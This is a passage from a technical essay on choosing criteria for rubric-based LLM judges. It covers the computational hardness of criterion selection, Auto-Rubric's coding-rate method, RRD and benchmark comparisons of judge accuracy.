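Greedy selection first picks D, which gets five pairs right. Adding E turns pairs 3 and 4 from wrong to tied, and adding F does the same for pairs 7 and 8, so neither raises the number of correct pairs. The greedy rubric stays at five, while E and F together get eight. Greedy selection therefore reaches 62.5 percent of the optimum, compared with the 75 percent it is guaranteed for two criteria under coverage.

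The shortfall can be much larger with more criteria. Suppose five criteria are each right on a different ten of 61 pairs and tied on the rest. A sixth is right on the remaining eleven pairs but wrong on the other fifty. Greedy selection takes the sixth criterion first, and each criterion it adds afterward only turns ten wrong pairs into ties. It finishes with eleven correct pairs, while the other five criteria alone would get fifty.

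Greedy search still has a weak guarantee. For every pair that the best k criteria get right together, at least one of them must be right individually, so the best single criterion among them gets at least 1/k of those pairs. A developer who keeps the best rubric found at any step of the greedy search therefore gets at least 1/k of the optimum. In the 61-pair example, this guarantees ten pairs, one fewer than the greedy rubric gets.

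Ranking criteria by right verdicts minus wrong ones, as Findeis and colleagues do, would avoid both mistakes, since D scores 1 while E and F score 4 each. But the ranking ignores overlap, so if the pool also contained a paraphrase of E, it would be as likely to pick E and the paraphrase as E and F.

The problem can become even harder when the developer has to keep a particular criterion. Suppose a company requires one that is wrong on every pair in the data, and each pair has exactly two other criteria that are right on it. The rubric is then right on a pair only if it includes both. If we draw the other criteria as points and each pair as a line joining the two that are right on it, the developer has to choose k points with as many lines among them as possible. This is the densest k-subgraph problem. It is NP-hard because it includes the question of whether some k points are all connected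 to each other, and no known polynomial-time method guarantees any fixed fraction of the optimum.

Set-conditioned judging needs a different argument, because the developer has no table of separate verdicts. A judge could get every pair right with one particular rubric and half of them right with any other. Testing one of the other rubrics would rule out only that rubric, so a search would have to test about half of all possible rubrics on average, even if P equalled NP. With real judges, similar rubrics probably produce similar results, but nobody has shown that the judges' accuracy is submodular or has any other property that would support a guarantee.

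### Sparse weights

Choosing criteria can also mean choosing weights, since a weight of zero removes a criterion. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, uses additive aggregation with nonnegative weights. A short rubric then corresponds to a list of weights that are mostly zero.

Natarajan (1995) proved that a general form of the problem of choosing the fewest criteria is NP-hard. Given a table of numbers and a target value for each row, the task is to find the fewest columns whose weighted sum comes within a set distance of the targets. For a rubric, each row could be an answer, each column a criterion, and each target the grade a person gave that answer.

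A small construction shows why choosing criteria is hard. Suppose 3M answers all have a target grade of 1, each criterion is met by exactly three of them, and the task is to decide whether some M of the criteria can reproduce the grades. Any M criteria have only 3M "met" verdicts between them, so they reproduce the grades only if each answer meets exactly one of them. Deciding whether such a set of criteria exists is the exact cover by 3-sets problem, which is NP-complete.

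Preference pairs provide less information than grades, since they show only which answer should score higher. If each criterion either ranks a pair correctly or ties, finding the fewest criteria that together rank every pair correctly is the set cover problem, which is also NP-hard. Greedy selection may use up to about 1 + ln N times as many criteria as necessary for N pairs, or 5.2 times as many for 70 pairs.

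### Choosing for variety

Auto-Rubric's original claim was about embeddings rather than verdicts. The relevant results come from linear algebra, where researchers have long studied how to choose a few representative columns from a table of numbers. One approach is to choose the columns that span the shape with the largest volume. For columns of length 1, the volume is 1 if they are at right angles to each other, and less otherwise.

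Ipsen and Saibaba (2025), in *Many (most?) column subset selection criteria are NP hard*, extend earlier proofs about this problem, again starting from exact cover by 3-sets. They turn each set of three elements into a column with 1/√3 in the three matching positions and 0 elsewhere. Two columns are at right angles, with a volume of 1, only if their sets share no element, as with {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}. The volume is 0.943 if the sets share one element and 0.745 if they share two. With 3M elements, M columns have a volume of 1 only if their sets form an exact cover, so finding the largest volume is NP-hard. Approximating it arbitrarily closely is also NP-hard.

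Ipsen and Saibaba don't discuss Auto-Rubric's measure of variety, the coding rate, but their construction carries over. For a rubric R with embeddings in the columns of E, the coding rate is

$$\mathcal{C}(R) = \tfrac{1}{2} \log\det\!\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|}\, E^\top E\right)$$

where ε is a fixed tolerance and |R| is the number of criteria. If every embedding has length 1, each diagonal entry of the matrix in brackets equals 1 + 1/(ε²|R|). By Hadamard's inequality, the determinant of such a matrix is at most the product of its diagonal entries, and equals it only if the embeddings are all at right angles. For rubrics of at most m criteria, this gives

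$$\mathcal{C}(R) \le \frac{m}{2} \log\!\left(1 + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 m}\right)$$

A smaller rubric has a lower maximum, so only m criteria whose embeddings are all at right angles to each other can reach this value. Deciding whether the pool contains m such criteria is as hard as exact cover, so the claim in the first version of Auto-Rubric is correct, at least if the embeddings can be any unit vectors. The construction needs more dimensions as the problem grows, but an actual embedding model has a fixed number of them.

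Xie, Huang and colleagues select criteria greedily, but the 1 − 1/e guarantee doesn't directly cover their formula. The guarantee requires that adding a criterion never lower the formula's value. Because the formula divides by |R|, the number of criteria selected so far, adding a near-duplicate can lower it. The guarantee applies if the developer fixes the final number of criteria in advance and divides by that number at every step. Even then, it covers only the variety of the embeddings, and a varied rubric may still rank answers badly.

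### Easy objectives

Some ways of measuring a rubric make the best one easy to find. Ipsen and Saibaba note that to minimise the sum of the squared entries in the chosen columns, a computer can sort the columns by length and take the shortest. There are as many possible subsets as before, but each column adds a fixed amount to the sum regardless of the others.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, provide an example with rubrics. They choose criteria for comparing AI systems rather than for matching preference labels, and they use item response theory, the statistical approach to exam scoring mentioned earlier. A criterion's information at ability level θ is

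$$I_j(\theta) = a_j^2\, P_j(\theta)\,\big(1 - P_j(\theta)\big)$$

where P_j(θ) is the probability that a system of that ability meets the criterion, and a_j measures how sharply the criterion separates weaker systems from stronger ones. For a given a_j, information is highest when half the systems at that level would meet the criterion. The information in a rubric is the sum over its criteria, so a program can find the best rubric by sorting.

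However, sorting may choose several criteria that distinguish the same systems. Chen, Sun and colleagues therefore maximise a weighted average of log(1 + I_S(θ)) over a range of ability levels, where I_S(θ) is the rubric's total information at level θ. Suppose there are two levels, weak and strong, with equal weight, and we want to choose two criteria. Two of the candidates each provide 3 units of information about weak systems and none about strong ones, while a third provides 2 units about strong systems only. Sorting picks the two criteria about weak systems. With the logarithm, greedy selection also picks one of these first, but then adds the criterion about strong systems, because it increases the average by 0.55 while the other criterion about weak systems increases it by 0.28.

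This objective is submodular and never falls when a criterion is added, so the 1 − 1/e guarantee applies. On one set of financial tasks, greedy selection needed 49 criteria instead of 131 to reach the target correlation. But Chen, Sun and colleagues obtained the guarantee by choosing an objective with no penalty for conflicts between criteria. The guarantee doesn't help a developer whose objective is the number of correctly ranked pairs.

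### Explaining choices with several rankings

Economists have studied a related problem, in which a person's choices from different menus are too inconsistent to follow from one ranking of the options. *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues, 2022) describes one response, which is to let the person apply different rankings, called rationales, to different menus. Enough rationales can explain any pattern of choices in which the person picks one option from each menu, so the question is how few are needed. Apesteguia and Ballester (2010) showed that finding the smallest number is computationally intractable in general. Demuynck (2011) showed that even deciding whether two are enough is NP-complete.

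These results don't apply to ordinary preference pairs, though they sound close to the rubric problem. If every menu has only two options, two rationales are always enough, because either a ranking or its reverse will favour the chosen option in each pair. The difficulty arises only with menus of three or more options. Rubrics also differ because one rule for combining criteria must work on every pair, whereas a person in the economists' model can switch rationales from menu to menu.

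Alcantud and colleagues study a version closer to additive aggregation, in which an option is chosen if more than a certain share of imaginary voters support it. They prove that the required share does not affect which patterns of choice the model can explain, but it does affect how many voters an explanation needs.

### How much the worst case matters

NP-hardness describes how the work grows as the pool and the rubric both get larger. If the rubric's size is fixed, trying every combination takes time polynomial in the size of the pool. With stored verdicts, finding the best 5 of 60 criteria takes seconds, and finding the best 5 of 1,000 would take about two and a quarter hours at a billion combinations per second. Trying every set of 10 from 1,000 is infeasible.

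Integer programming might handle some of these larger cases. Let x_j be 1 if the rubric includes criterion j and 0 otherwise, and let y_i be 1 if the rubric gets pair i right. Let s_ij be 1, −1 or 0 if criterion j is right, wrong or tied on pair i. With equal weights, the problem is

$$\max \sum_i y_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j s_{ij}\,x_j \ge (k+1)\,y_i - k \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_j x_j \le k$$

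When y_i is 1, the constraint requires more right verdicts than wrong ones. When y_i is 0, it always holds, because k criteria can't produce a total below −k. For 1,000 criteria and 70 pairs, the program has 1,070 yes-or-no variables and 71 constraints. A solver can rule out large groups of rubrics at once by showing that none of them could beat the best one found so far. If it runs out of time, it still reports an upper limit on the optimum.

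Nobody appears to have published a test of this method on rubrics, so the largest pool it can handle is unknown. *Rules Before Oracles* argues that an exact optimum isn't available for comparison because coverage is NP-hard, but NP-hardness doesn't rule out computing the optimum for a single table of moderate size.

The tables used in the hardness proof may also be rare in practice. Any of them can be created with real text, since a criterion can quote the preferred answers from certain pairs, much like the earlier one that listed 70 opening sentences. But nobody would want such criteria in a rubric. Tables from sensible criteria probably have more regular patterns, which might make good rubrics easier to find.

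Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, provide some evidence from legal and financial reviews of company deals. Experts wrote 58 to 73 criteria for each of four test tasks. A language model generated a large pool of candidates, and a judge model decided which candidates matched which expert criteria. Greedy selection of 60 candidates covered 87.6 percent of the experts' criteria on average, as much as the whole pool covered, so the greedy choice was optimal according to the judge's labels.

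This was an easy test for greedy selection, though. Each step covers at least one more expert criterion until every criterion the pool can cover has been covered. With 60 steps and at most about 73 criteria, greedy selection was almost certain to reach the limit. A budget of ten or twenty candidates would have been more informative.

The greedy method also had access to the experts' criteria, which a developer normally wouldn't have. When Karkehabadi and colleagues ranked the same candidates without using those criteria, the top 60 covered only 34.9 percent. Their ranking favoured candidates that resembled others in the pool, which tends to select repeats, so a better rule might have covered more. Still, the difference of 52.7 percentage points between the two methods suggests that the main obstacle was a lack of information about which criteria mattered, rather than computing time.

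Preference labels supply some of that information, but a developer can fit them too closely. Clifford and colleagues compared two ways of choosing 30 criteria, across three datasets and six language models. One selected criteria greedily to maximise the accuracy of a majority vote on the training pairs. The other ranked criteria by each one's number of right verdicts minus wrong ones. The table gives the average accuracy of a majority vote, in percent.

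| Source of criteria | Selection | Training pairs | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | greedy | 70.5 | 61.5 |
| Original method | separate ranking | 66.8 | 62.7 |
| Improved method | greedy | 70.8 | 65.8 |
| Improved method | separate ranking | 69.4 | 65.9 |

Greedy selection fitted the training pairs better, but its advantage disappeared on new pairs. With the original criteria, its accuracy fell by 9.0 points from training pairs to new ones, compared with 4.1 points for the separate ranking. An exact method would fit the training pairs at least as well as greedy selection, but these results give little reason to expect it to do better on new pairs. The improved criteria raised accuracy on new pairs by 3 to 4 points under either selection method.

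Clifford and colleagues also found that accuracy on Chatbot Arena, a dataset of users' preferences between chatbots, fell beyond 20 to 30 criteria because weaker criteria outvoted better ones. The selection method hardly mattered when a language model read the original criteria as a set and made its own decision. Accuracy on new pairs was then 64.5 percent with greedy selection and 64.1 percent with the separate ranking.

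## Selecting criteria for variety

In Clifford and colleagues' experiments, choosing criteria to fit the preference labels more closely did not help on new pairs. A developer can also select criteria without using the labels. *Auto-Rubric* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses labels to write and check criteria, but then selects the criteria whose meanings differ most from one another.

### From seventy pairs to five headings

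Auto-Rubric's main experiment starts with 4,626 pairs of answers compared by people, taken from the general part of HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset. A program draws ten pairs at a time. For each pair, the open model Qwen3-32B receives the prompt, both answers and the label, and proposes several criteria. The same model then runs the label-consistency check. If it picks the wrong answer, it receives the failed criteria with feedback on the error and writes a new set. This repeats for up to ten rounds.

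The share of HelpSteer3 pairs that the model judged correctly rose from 86.1 percent at the start to 95.8 percent at the end. On UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 labelled, the share rose from 93.9 to 99.2 percent. Xie, Huang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's labels follow more uniform patterns than people's. A model that is given the winning answer can always write some criteria that favour it, so neither rise shows that the criteria are good. The check also tests all of a pair's criteria together, so a useless criterion passes if the others lead the judge to the right answer.

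Next, the program converts every criterion to an embedding. It pools the new criteria with those it kept from earlier batches and selects again from the combined pool. It selects greedily, each time adding the criterion that most increases the coding rate. The process ends when the gain stays below 0.002 for two iterations in a row. In the main experiment, this happened after seven batches, or 70 pairs (1.5 percent of the dataset).

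Finally, a language model arranges the selected criteria under five headings:

- factual accuracy and consistency with the context
- strict compliance with requirements
- clarity and structure
- comprehensive coverage
- faithfulness to the narrative and its setting

The published rubric has four checks under each heading, such as whether an answer follows explicit limits on format and length. The model may merge or reword criteria during selection, so the rubric is not strictly a subset of the pool. The judge reads the whole rubric at once and ranks the answers, which is called set-conditioned judging.

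The main advantage of selecting this way is that it takes fewer model calls. Writing and checking criteria for 70 pairs takes at most about 1,400 calls, if each of the ten rounds needs one call to write and one to judge. Selecting among the criteria needs no judge calls, because it only compares embeddings. The greedy search described earlier, which tested rubrics from a pool of 60 criteria with a set-conditioned judge, took 20,300 calls.

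### The coding rate

The coding rate comes from research on data compression. Yu, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations*, use it to estimate how many bits per vector a computer needs to store a set of vectors, if the stored copies may differ from the originals by a tolerance ε. Vectors that point in only a few directions are easy to compress and have a low rate. Auto-Rubric's version, given earlier for a rubric R with embeddings in the columns of E, is

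$$\mathcal{C}(R) = \tfrac{1}{2} \log\det\!\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|}\, E^\top E\right)$$

where I is the identity matrix. If all embeddings have length 1, the entries of EᵀE are the similarities between criteria. An entry is 1 for two identical embeddings and 0 for two at right angles. As *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains, the determinant of such a table of similarities measures diversity by the volume that the vectors span.

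With a tolerance of 0.5, the factor 1/ε² equals 4, and a single criterion scores ½ ln(1 + 4), or 0.805. For two criteria with similarity s, the determinant is 9 − 4s². They score 1.099 if they are at right angles, 1.040 if s is 0.5, and 0.875 if s is 0.9.

To see what happens with paraphrases, suppose the walking-tour criteria "The route avoids long stairs and steep climbs", "The answer names a starting point" and "The answer gives opening times for the sights" have embeddings at right angles to each other, and a paraphrase has the same embedding as the original.

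| Rubric | Coding rate |
|---|---|
| Stairs | 0.805 |
| Stairs, paraphrase of stairs | 0.805 |
| Stairs, starting point | 1.099 |
| Stairs, starting point, paraphrase of starting point | 1.073 |
| Stairs, starting point, paraphrases of both | 1.099 |
| Stairs, starting point, opening times | 1.271 |

The formula divides by the number of criteria, so copying an entire rubric doesn't change its score. Copying only one of two criteria makes the mix less even and lowers the score from 1.099 to 1.073.

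The original formula also multiplies by the number of embedding dimensions, a factor that Auto-Rubric leaves out. With 1,024 dimensions, a tolerance of 0.5 in Auto-Rubric's formula corresponds to one of 16 in the original. An error of 16 makes no sense for vectors of length 1, so Auto-Rubric's score isn't a meaningful bit count, but it can still rank rubrics by variety.

Yu, Chan and colleagues also use the coding rate to train a network. Their objective is a high rate for all the network's vectors together and a low rate for the vectors within each class, which spreads the classes apart and keeps each class compact. Auto-Rubric keeps only the first part of this objective, which doesn't depend on classes.

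### What the size penalty changes

The 1 − 1/e guarantee for greedy selection doesn't directly cover Auto-Rubric's formula. The guarantee requires that adding a criterion never lower the score, and the fall to 1.073 violates this. It also requires diminishing returns, which the formula lacks. Adding a paraphrase of the starting-point criterion to the rubric with stairs and starting point lowers the score by 0.025. If that rubric already contains a paraphrase of the stairs criterion, the same addition raises the score by 0.025, because it makes the mix even again.

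The fixed divisor solves both problems. *Lazy and Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process* (2022) notes that a log-determinant never falls as items are added if the smallest eigenvalue of the full matrix is at least 1. This condition always holds with a fixed divisor, because the matrix is then the identity plus a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications* (2017) discusses a function of the same form, which measures how much information a set of data points provides.

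If the divisor is 3 throughout, the criteria about stairs and starting point together score 0.847. Adding a paraphrase of either raises the score by 0.226, while adding the criterion about opening times raises it by 0.424. A different criterion still adds more than a duplicate, but every addition raises the score, so the developer has to decide in advance how many criteria to select.

The size penalty probably affects when the search stops more than which criteria it picks, because every candidate at a given step would produce a rubric of the same size and so have the same divisor. Greedy selection also tends to work well in related problems. *Faster Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Processes* (2017) cites several studies in which it came close to the optimum, whether or not a guarantee applied.

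The stopping rule is more of a concern, because the penalty caps the score. With a tolerance of 0.5, no rubric can reach 2, however varied it is. Ten criteria at right angles score 1.68 and a hundred score 1.96. The 43rd such criterion adds less than 0.002, even though it has nothing in common with the first 42. Auto-Rubric might reach its threshold somewhat later, because a batch can add several criteria at once, but the gains shrink in the same way.

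Xie, Huang and colleagues take the early stop as evidence that a tiny part of the dataset is enough to capture the core of people's preferences. However, the coding rate would level off even if every new batch raised a new concern. They acknowledge that the size penalty eventually outweighs what redundant criteria add, but the calculation shows that the penalty also shrinks the gain from non-redundant ones.

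### Choosing without the labels

The coding rate does not take verdicts into account, so once a criterion has passed the check on its own pair, its accuracy on other pairs does not affect whether the program selects it. If one criterion is right on 90 percent of pairs and another on 45 percent, the program will pick the second whenever its wording is less similar to that of the criteria already selected.

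The first pick is arbitrary, because every criterion with an embedding of length 1 gets the same score on its own, 0.805. The second pick is the criterion least similar to the first, which favors unusual criteria. For example, "The route follows a river" is unlike most statements about good answers, so it may enter the rubric before a second useful criterion about accuracy.

Embeddings also tend to group texts by topic, so "The answer is brief" and "The answer is detailed" may have similar embeddings, although they usually favour opposite answers. The program could then keep either one and treat the other as a near-duplicate, with no information about which one people prefer.

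Removing repeats can also discard evidence. If 40 of 70 pairs lead to a criterion about accuracy, people probably often care about accuracy. The coding rate gives that criterion no more weight than one that came from a single pair, and the model that writes the headings receives only the selected criteria.

Once the rubric is finished, Xie, Huang and colleagues measure accuracy using each heading alone, then remove that heading from the full rubric to see how far accuracy falls.

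| Heading | Pairs where it favours an answer (%) | Right on those pairs (%) | Loss when removed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 91.9 | 62.8 | 4.4 |
| Compliance | 85.9 | 59.2 | 3.7 |
| Clarity and structure | 97.9 | 65.1 | 7.1 |
| Comprehensive coverage | 97.2 | 65.9 | 4.8 |
| Narrative and context | 71.9 | 68.2 | 3.7 |

Each heading alone is only moderately better than chance. The losses in the last column add up to 23.7 points, far more than the whole rubric gained for any judge on any of the four main benchmarks, so they can't be separate shares of the rubric's benefit. A set-conditioned judge may apply the remaining headings differently when one is missing, so removing a heading can do more harm than the loss of its advice alone.

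### Results and ablations

With the HelpSteer3 rubric, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 74.4 to 80.9 percent. *Auto-Rubric* compares this result with those from two other ways of instructing the same judge. One uses a general judging instruction from the chatbot benchmark Arena-Hard. The other uses Inverse Constitutional AI, which ranks criteria by how often they match the labels.

| Judge, accuracy on RewardBench 2 (%) | No rubric | Arena-Hard instruction | Inverse Constitutional AI | Auto-Rubric |
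|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.4 | 78.9 | 79.7 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.3 | 84.0 | 83.4 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.6 | 83.2 | 82.6 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 87.5 | 86.5 |
| GPT-4o | 72.0 | 74.1 | 75.0 | 78.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 86.7 | 85.0 | 86.2 | 86.9 |

Auto-Rubric scored highest with three of the six judges, most clearly with GPT-4o. The Arena-Hard instruction scored highest with Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, although it was written without any of these preference pairs.

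Averaged over four benchmarks (RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench), Auto-Rubric and Inverse Constitutional AI were 0.15 points apart with both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-235B. Inverse Constitutional AI led by 1.0 point with Qwen3-14B. Auto-Rubric led by 2.7 points with Qwen3-32B, but almost all of that lead came from JudgeBench, where it scored 80.9 percent and Inverse Constitutional AI scored 70.9 percent. The two methods also write and present their criteria differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ignoring labels during selection, but it suggests that selecting for variety is not much worse, and perhaps no worse, than selecting by agreement with the labels.

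A better test of the coding rate is an ablation that replaces it with random selection and keeps the other steps. The judge was Qwen3-32B.

| Version | RewardBench 2 (%) | RM-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 75.6 | 85.7 |
| Random selection | 79.1 | 86.8 |
| One attempt at writing, no revision | 79.8 | 86.1 |
| Revision without seeing the failed criteria | 82.0 | 85.8 |
| Selected criteria as a plain list | 81.1 | 87.4 |
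| Five headings without checks | 80.8 | 87.6 |
| Full method | 82.3 | 88.1 |

Randomly selected criteria raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.6 points, and selecting for variety added another 3.2. Random selection may vary a good deal between draws, but the 3.2-point gap is large compared with the variation in the full method, which had a standard deviation of 0.35 points on RewardBench 2 when Xie, Huang and colleagues repeated it five times with different pairs. On RM-Bench, selecting by coding rate beat random selection by 1.3 points.

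The five headings without checks provided more than three quarters of the full method's gain on both benchmarks. They are short, familiar statements about accuracy, compliance, clarity, coverage and context. Much of the benefit may come from having the judge assess several ordinary qualities before its verdict, rather than from information in the 70 pairs.

The gains were also uneven. On RewardBench 2, Qwen3-32B improved from 56.9 to 82.4 percent in the Ties category, where prompts have several acceptable answers. It improved from 77.1 to 87.5 percent on safety, but its mathematics score rose by only 0.6 points. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the HelpSteer3 rubric lowered accuracy on RM-Bench from 87.7 to 83.2 percent.

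For these scores, the judge voted ten times on each RewardBench 2 case, five times on each case from RewardBench and JudgeBench, and once on each RM-Bench case. The rubric's benefit on RewardBench 2 stayed at six to seven points with anywhere from one to thirty votes, so voting doesn't explain it. But running a reasoning model ten times for every decision would take a lot of compute during training, while a scalar reward model runs only once per answer.

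Xie, Huang and colleagues also used the HelpSteer3 rubric to produce training data. A judge applied it to label answers to prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on those labels for two epochs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a policy to favour the preferred answers without computing a reward for each new one. DPO tests a rubric less severely than reinforcement learning does, because the labels are fixed before training and the policy can't keep trying new answers and shifting toward those the judge overrates.

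### The claim of 370,000 times less data

*Auto-Rubric* claims to need about 370,000 times less preference data than a fully trained reward model. It used 70 pairs, so the ratio implies about 26 million for the reward model. The claim may be correct as a count of preference pairs, but we can infer little from it about how much the judge learned from those 70.

Qwen3-8B scored 74.4 percent on RewardBench 2 with no rubric and no pairs from HelpSteer3. Adding the Arena-Hard instruction raised this to 78.9 percent, again with no pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scalar reward model built from the same language model and trained on a very large preference dataset, scored 78.2 percent. The same way of counting would imply that the Arena-Hard judge needs infinitely less data than Skywork, because it leaves out everything Qwen3 learned about good answers in its own training.

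Results with Llama-3.1-8B, an older model of the same size, show how much the method depends on that knowledge.

| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 (%) | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without a rubric | 74.4 | 43.8 |
| Judge with the HelpSteer3 rubric | 80.9 | 45.4 |
| Skywork reward model built from the same language model | 78.2 | 86.5 |

The same rubric improved Qwen3-8B by 6.5 points but Llama by only 1.6. Even with the rubric, Llama scored far below Qwen3-8B without it. A rubric can require a judge to check factual accuracy, but it doesn't supply the facts needed for the check. Xie, Huang and colleagues therefore describe the rubric as multiplying the judge's ability rather than replacing it.

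Large-scale preference training had a much bigger effect on Llama. The Llama version of Skywork in the table, which was trained on more data than the Qwen3 version, scored 86.5 percent on RewardBench 2 and averaged 90.9 percent on the four benchmarks. Auto-Rubric averaged 84.6 percent with Qwen3-8B and 89.3 percent with Qwen3-235B, which has about thirty times as many parameters as the Skywork model. The claim that an 8-billion-parameter judge outperforms fully trained reward models is therefore true for the Qwen3 version of Skywork but not for the Llama version.

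The source of the pairs also made little difference. Qwen3-8B scored 80.9 percent on RewardBench 2 with rubrics from HelpSteer3, which has human labels, and 80.5 percent with rubrics from UltraFeedback, which has labels from GPT-4. This result is consistent with Auto-Rubric's premise that people's preferences share a few general principles. It is equally consistent with the judge having already learned these principles, in which case the model would have produced them from almost any reasonable pairs.

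Turning the 70 pairs into general statements did help more than giving the judge a few raw examples. Qwen3-32B averaged 82.5 percent on the four benchmarks with the rubric, and 81.5 percent when the researchers put five example comparisons in the judge's instructions instead.

### Merging instead of selecting

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* applies the same approach to images but has a language model merge the verified candidates instead of selecting among them. About 87 percent of candidates pass the label-consistency check on the first attempt, and the program eventually discards fewer than 4 percent. The published rubric for generated images has ten headings with four tips each, on subjects such as lighting, anatomy and legible text.

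Merging has no explicit objective, but the merging model receives every candidate that passed. If forty of them mention distorted hands, it can make that subject prominent, whereas the coding rate would count thirty-nine of them as repeats. It can also resolve contradictions, which embeddings may not reveal, though it may not do either reliably.

Merged rubrics were more accurate with more candidates per pair. On HPDv3, a large set of human choices between generated images, Qwen3-VL-8B matched the human choice on 67.2 percent of pairs without a rubric. Merged rubrics raised this to 69.8 percent with one candidate per pair, 70.2 percent with five, 72.1 percent with ten and 74.4 percent with twenty. Accuracy was still rising at twenty, the largest number tested, but the coding rate would probably have levelled off long before that. This is another reason to doubt that a flat coding rate means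 the rubric is complete.

Rubrics written by one model also helped another. In a separate experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.9 percent on HPDv3 without a rubric, 77.5 percent with one written by Qwen3-VL-8B and 79.2 percent with its own. The weaker model's rubric raised the score by 1.6 points, slightly less than half the 3.3-point gain from Gemini's own rubric, although the paper describes it as more than half.

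These averages hide a serious fault in the judges, whose choices depend heavily on the order of the images. Qwen3-VL-8B was right on 84.5 percent of HPDv3 pairs in their original order, but on only 49.9 percent after the researchers swapped the two images. The merged rubric raised these figures to 86.0 and 54.4 percent, so most of the dependence on order remained. When the researchers gave the rubric writer human-chosen examples with explanations of why one image was better, accuracy rose to 90.1 and 79.8 percent, an average of 85.0. The human explanations helped far more than the automatic rubric did, but the examples came from the benchmark's own training data and may have suited its test unusually well.

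*Auto-Rubric as Reward* also uses the judge to train image generators. The generator produces two images for a prompt, the judge compares them using the rubric, and the winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser −0.1. Training with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge raised FLUX.1-dev's score from 0.66 to 0.80 on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the requested objects and attributes. The same training without a rubric reached 0.77, so the rubric accounts for 0.03 of the 0.14 gain. On DPG-Bench, which uses long, detailed prompts, the score rose from 83.8 to 85.0 without the rubric and to 85.8 with it.

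Each comparison in training uses a single call, with the images in one order. Even with the merged rubric, Gemini's accuracy on HPDv3 pairs was 92.2 percent in one order and 64.4 percent in the other, so swapping the two images would often reverse their rewards. Judging every pair in both orders would reveal these cases but require twice as many calls.

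## Selecting criteria that predict preferences

Auto-Rubric's coding rate measures how varied a rubric is, but not whether its criteria rank answers well. Four methods from 2026 use verdicts or preference labels to choose criteria. Three build a rubric before training starts, and the fourth decides during training which criteria from an existing rubric to judge.

### Splitting criteria that most answers meet

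A criterion that nearly every answer meets can't separate a good answer from a better one. Meta researchers describe a method called Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD) in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*. RRD writes a separate rubric for each prompt and splits the criteria that nearly every answer meets.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write four answers to the prompt. A language model reads the prompt and all eight answers, then proposes criteria. A judge checks every answer against every criterion. If more than two answers meet a criterion, the language model writes two narrower ones. For the walking tour, "The answer names a starting point" might lead to "The answer explains how to reach the starting point without stairs".

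New criteria then go through two filters. The first compares answers from GPT-4o with answers from the much weaker Llama3-8B, and discards any criterion that favours the weaker model. The second uses a language model to discard any criterion that contradicts an existing one or has at least 70 percent of its meaning covered by existing ones. The process stops after 15 rejections. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

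RRD uses no preference labels. Its first filter relies instead on the assumption that the stronger model writes better answers. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption can fail where people prefer caution or brevity, and recommend turning the filter off in those cases.

A related problem appears in one of their published examples, in which a user asks for the shortest possible sales email for a website-speed service. The seven initial criteria include a limit of 100 words and a ban on technical details unrelated to benefits. One of the thirty criteria in the final rubric mentions brevity, but it sets no limit, and most of the others reward additions such as case studies, statistics, a metaphor and the technologies used. Two criteria reward a mention of search rankings, so the second filter failed to remove an obvious repeat.

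### How overlap limits accuracy

The argument for RRD rests on a bound on the judge's error rate under additive aggregation. Let Y be +1 if people preferred the first answer and −1 if they preferred the second. Criterion k casts a vote Ŷ_k, which is also +1 or −1, or 0 for a tie. Its edge μ_k is its average vote in the right direction, so a criterion that is right on 60 percent of pairs and wrong on 40 percent has an edge of 0.2. If Z_k is the part of the vote that the label doesn't explain, the weighted total is

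$$\sum_k w_k \hat{Y}_k = Y\,w^\top\mu + w^\top Z$$

Here wᵀμ is the sum of each weight times its edge. The noise wᵀZ has variance wᵀΣw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the Z_k.

Suppose people preferred the first answer. The judge fails to choose it only if wᵀZ is at most −wᵀμ. For any positive number λ, Markov's inequality limits the probability of this to e^(−λwᵀμ) times the average of e^(−λwᵀZ). If the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with the same variance, that average is at most e^(λ²wᵀΣw/2). The product is smallest when λ equals wᵀμ divided by wᵀΣw, which gives

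$$P(\text{error}) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(w^\top\mu)^2}{w^\top\Sigma w}\right)$$

The same steps work if people preferred the second answer. A good rubric therefore has a high ratio of squared signal to noise.

Two criteria with equal weights, each with an edge of 0.2 and a variance of 1, have a combined squared signal of (0.2 + 0.2)² = 0.16. If their noise is uncorrelated, the combined variance is 2 and the ratio of squared signal to variance is 0.08. If the criteria are identical, the combined variance is 4 and the ratio is 0.04, the same as for one criterion alone.

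Correlation also limits what a long rubric can achieve. For m criteria with equal weights, edge μ, variance σ² and correlation ρ between every two of them, the ratio is

$$\frac{m\,\mu^2}{\sigma^2\,\big(1+(m-1)\rho\big)}$$

With an edge of 0.2, a variance of 1 and a correlation of just 0.1, twenty criteria are equivalent to about seven uncorrelated ones. Adding more criteria never raises the ratio above 0.4, the value for ten uncorrelated criteria.

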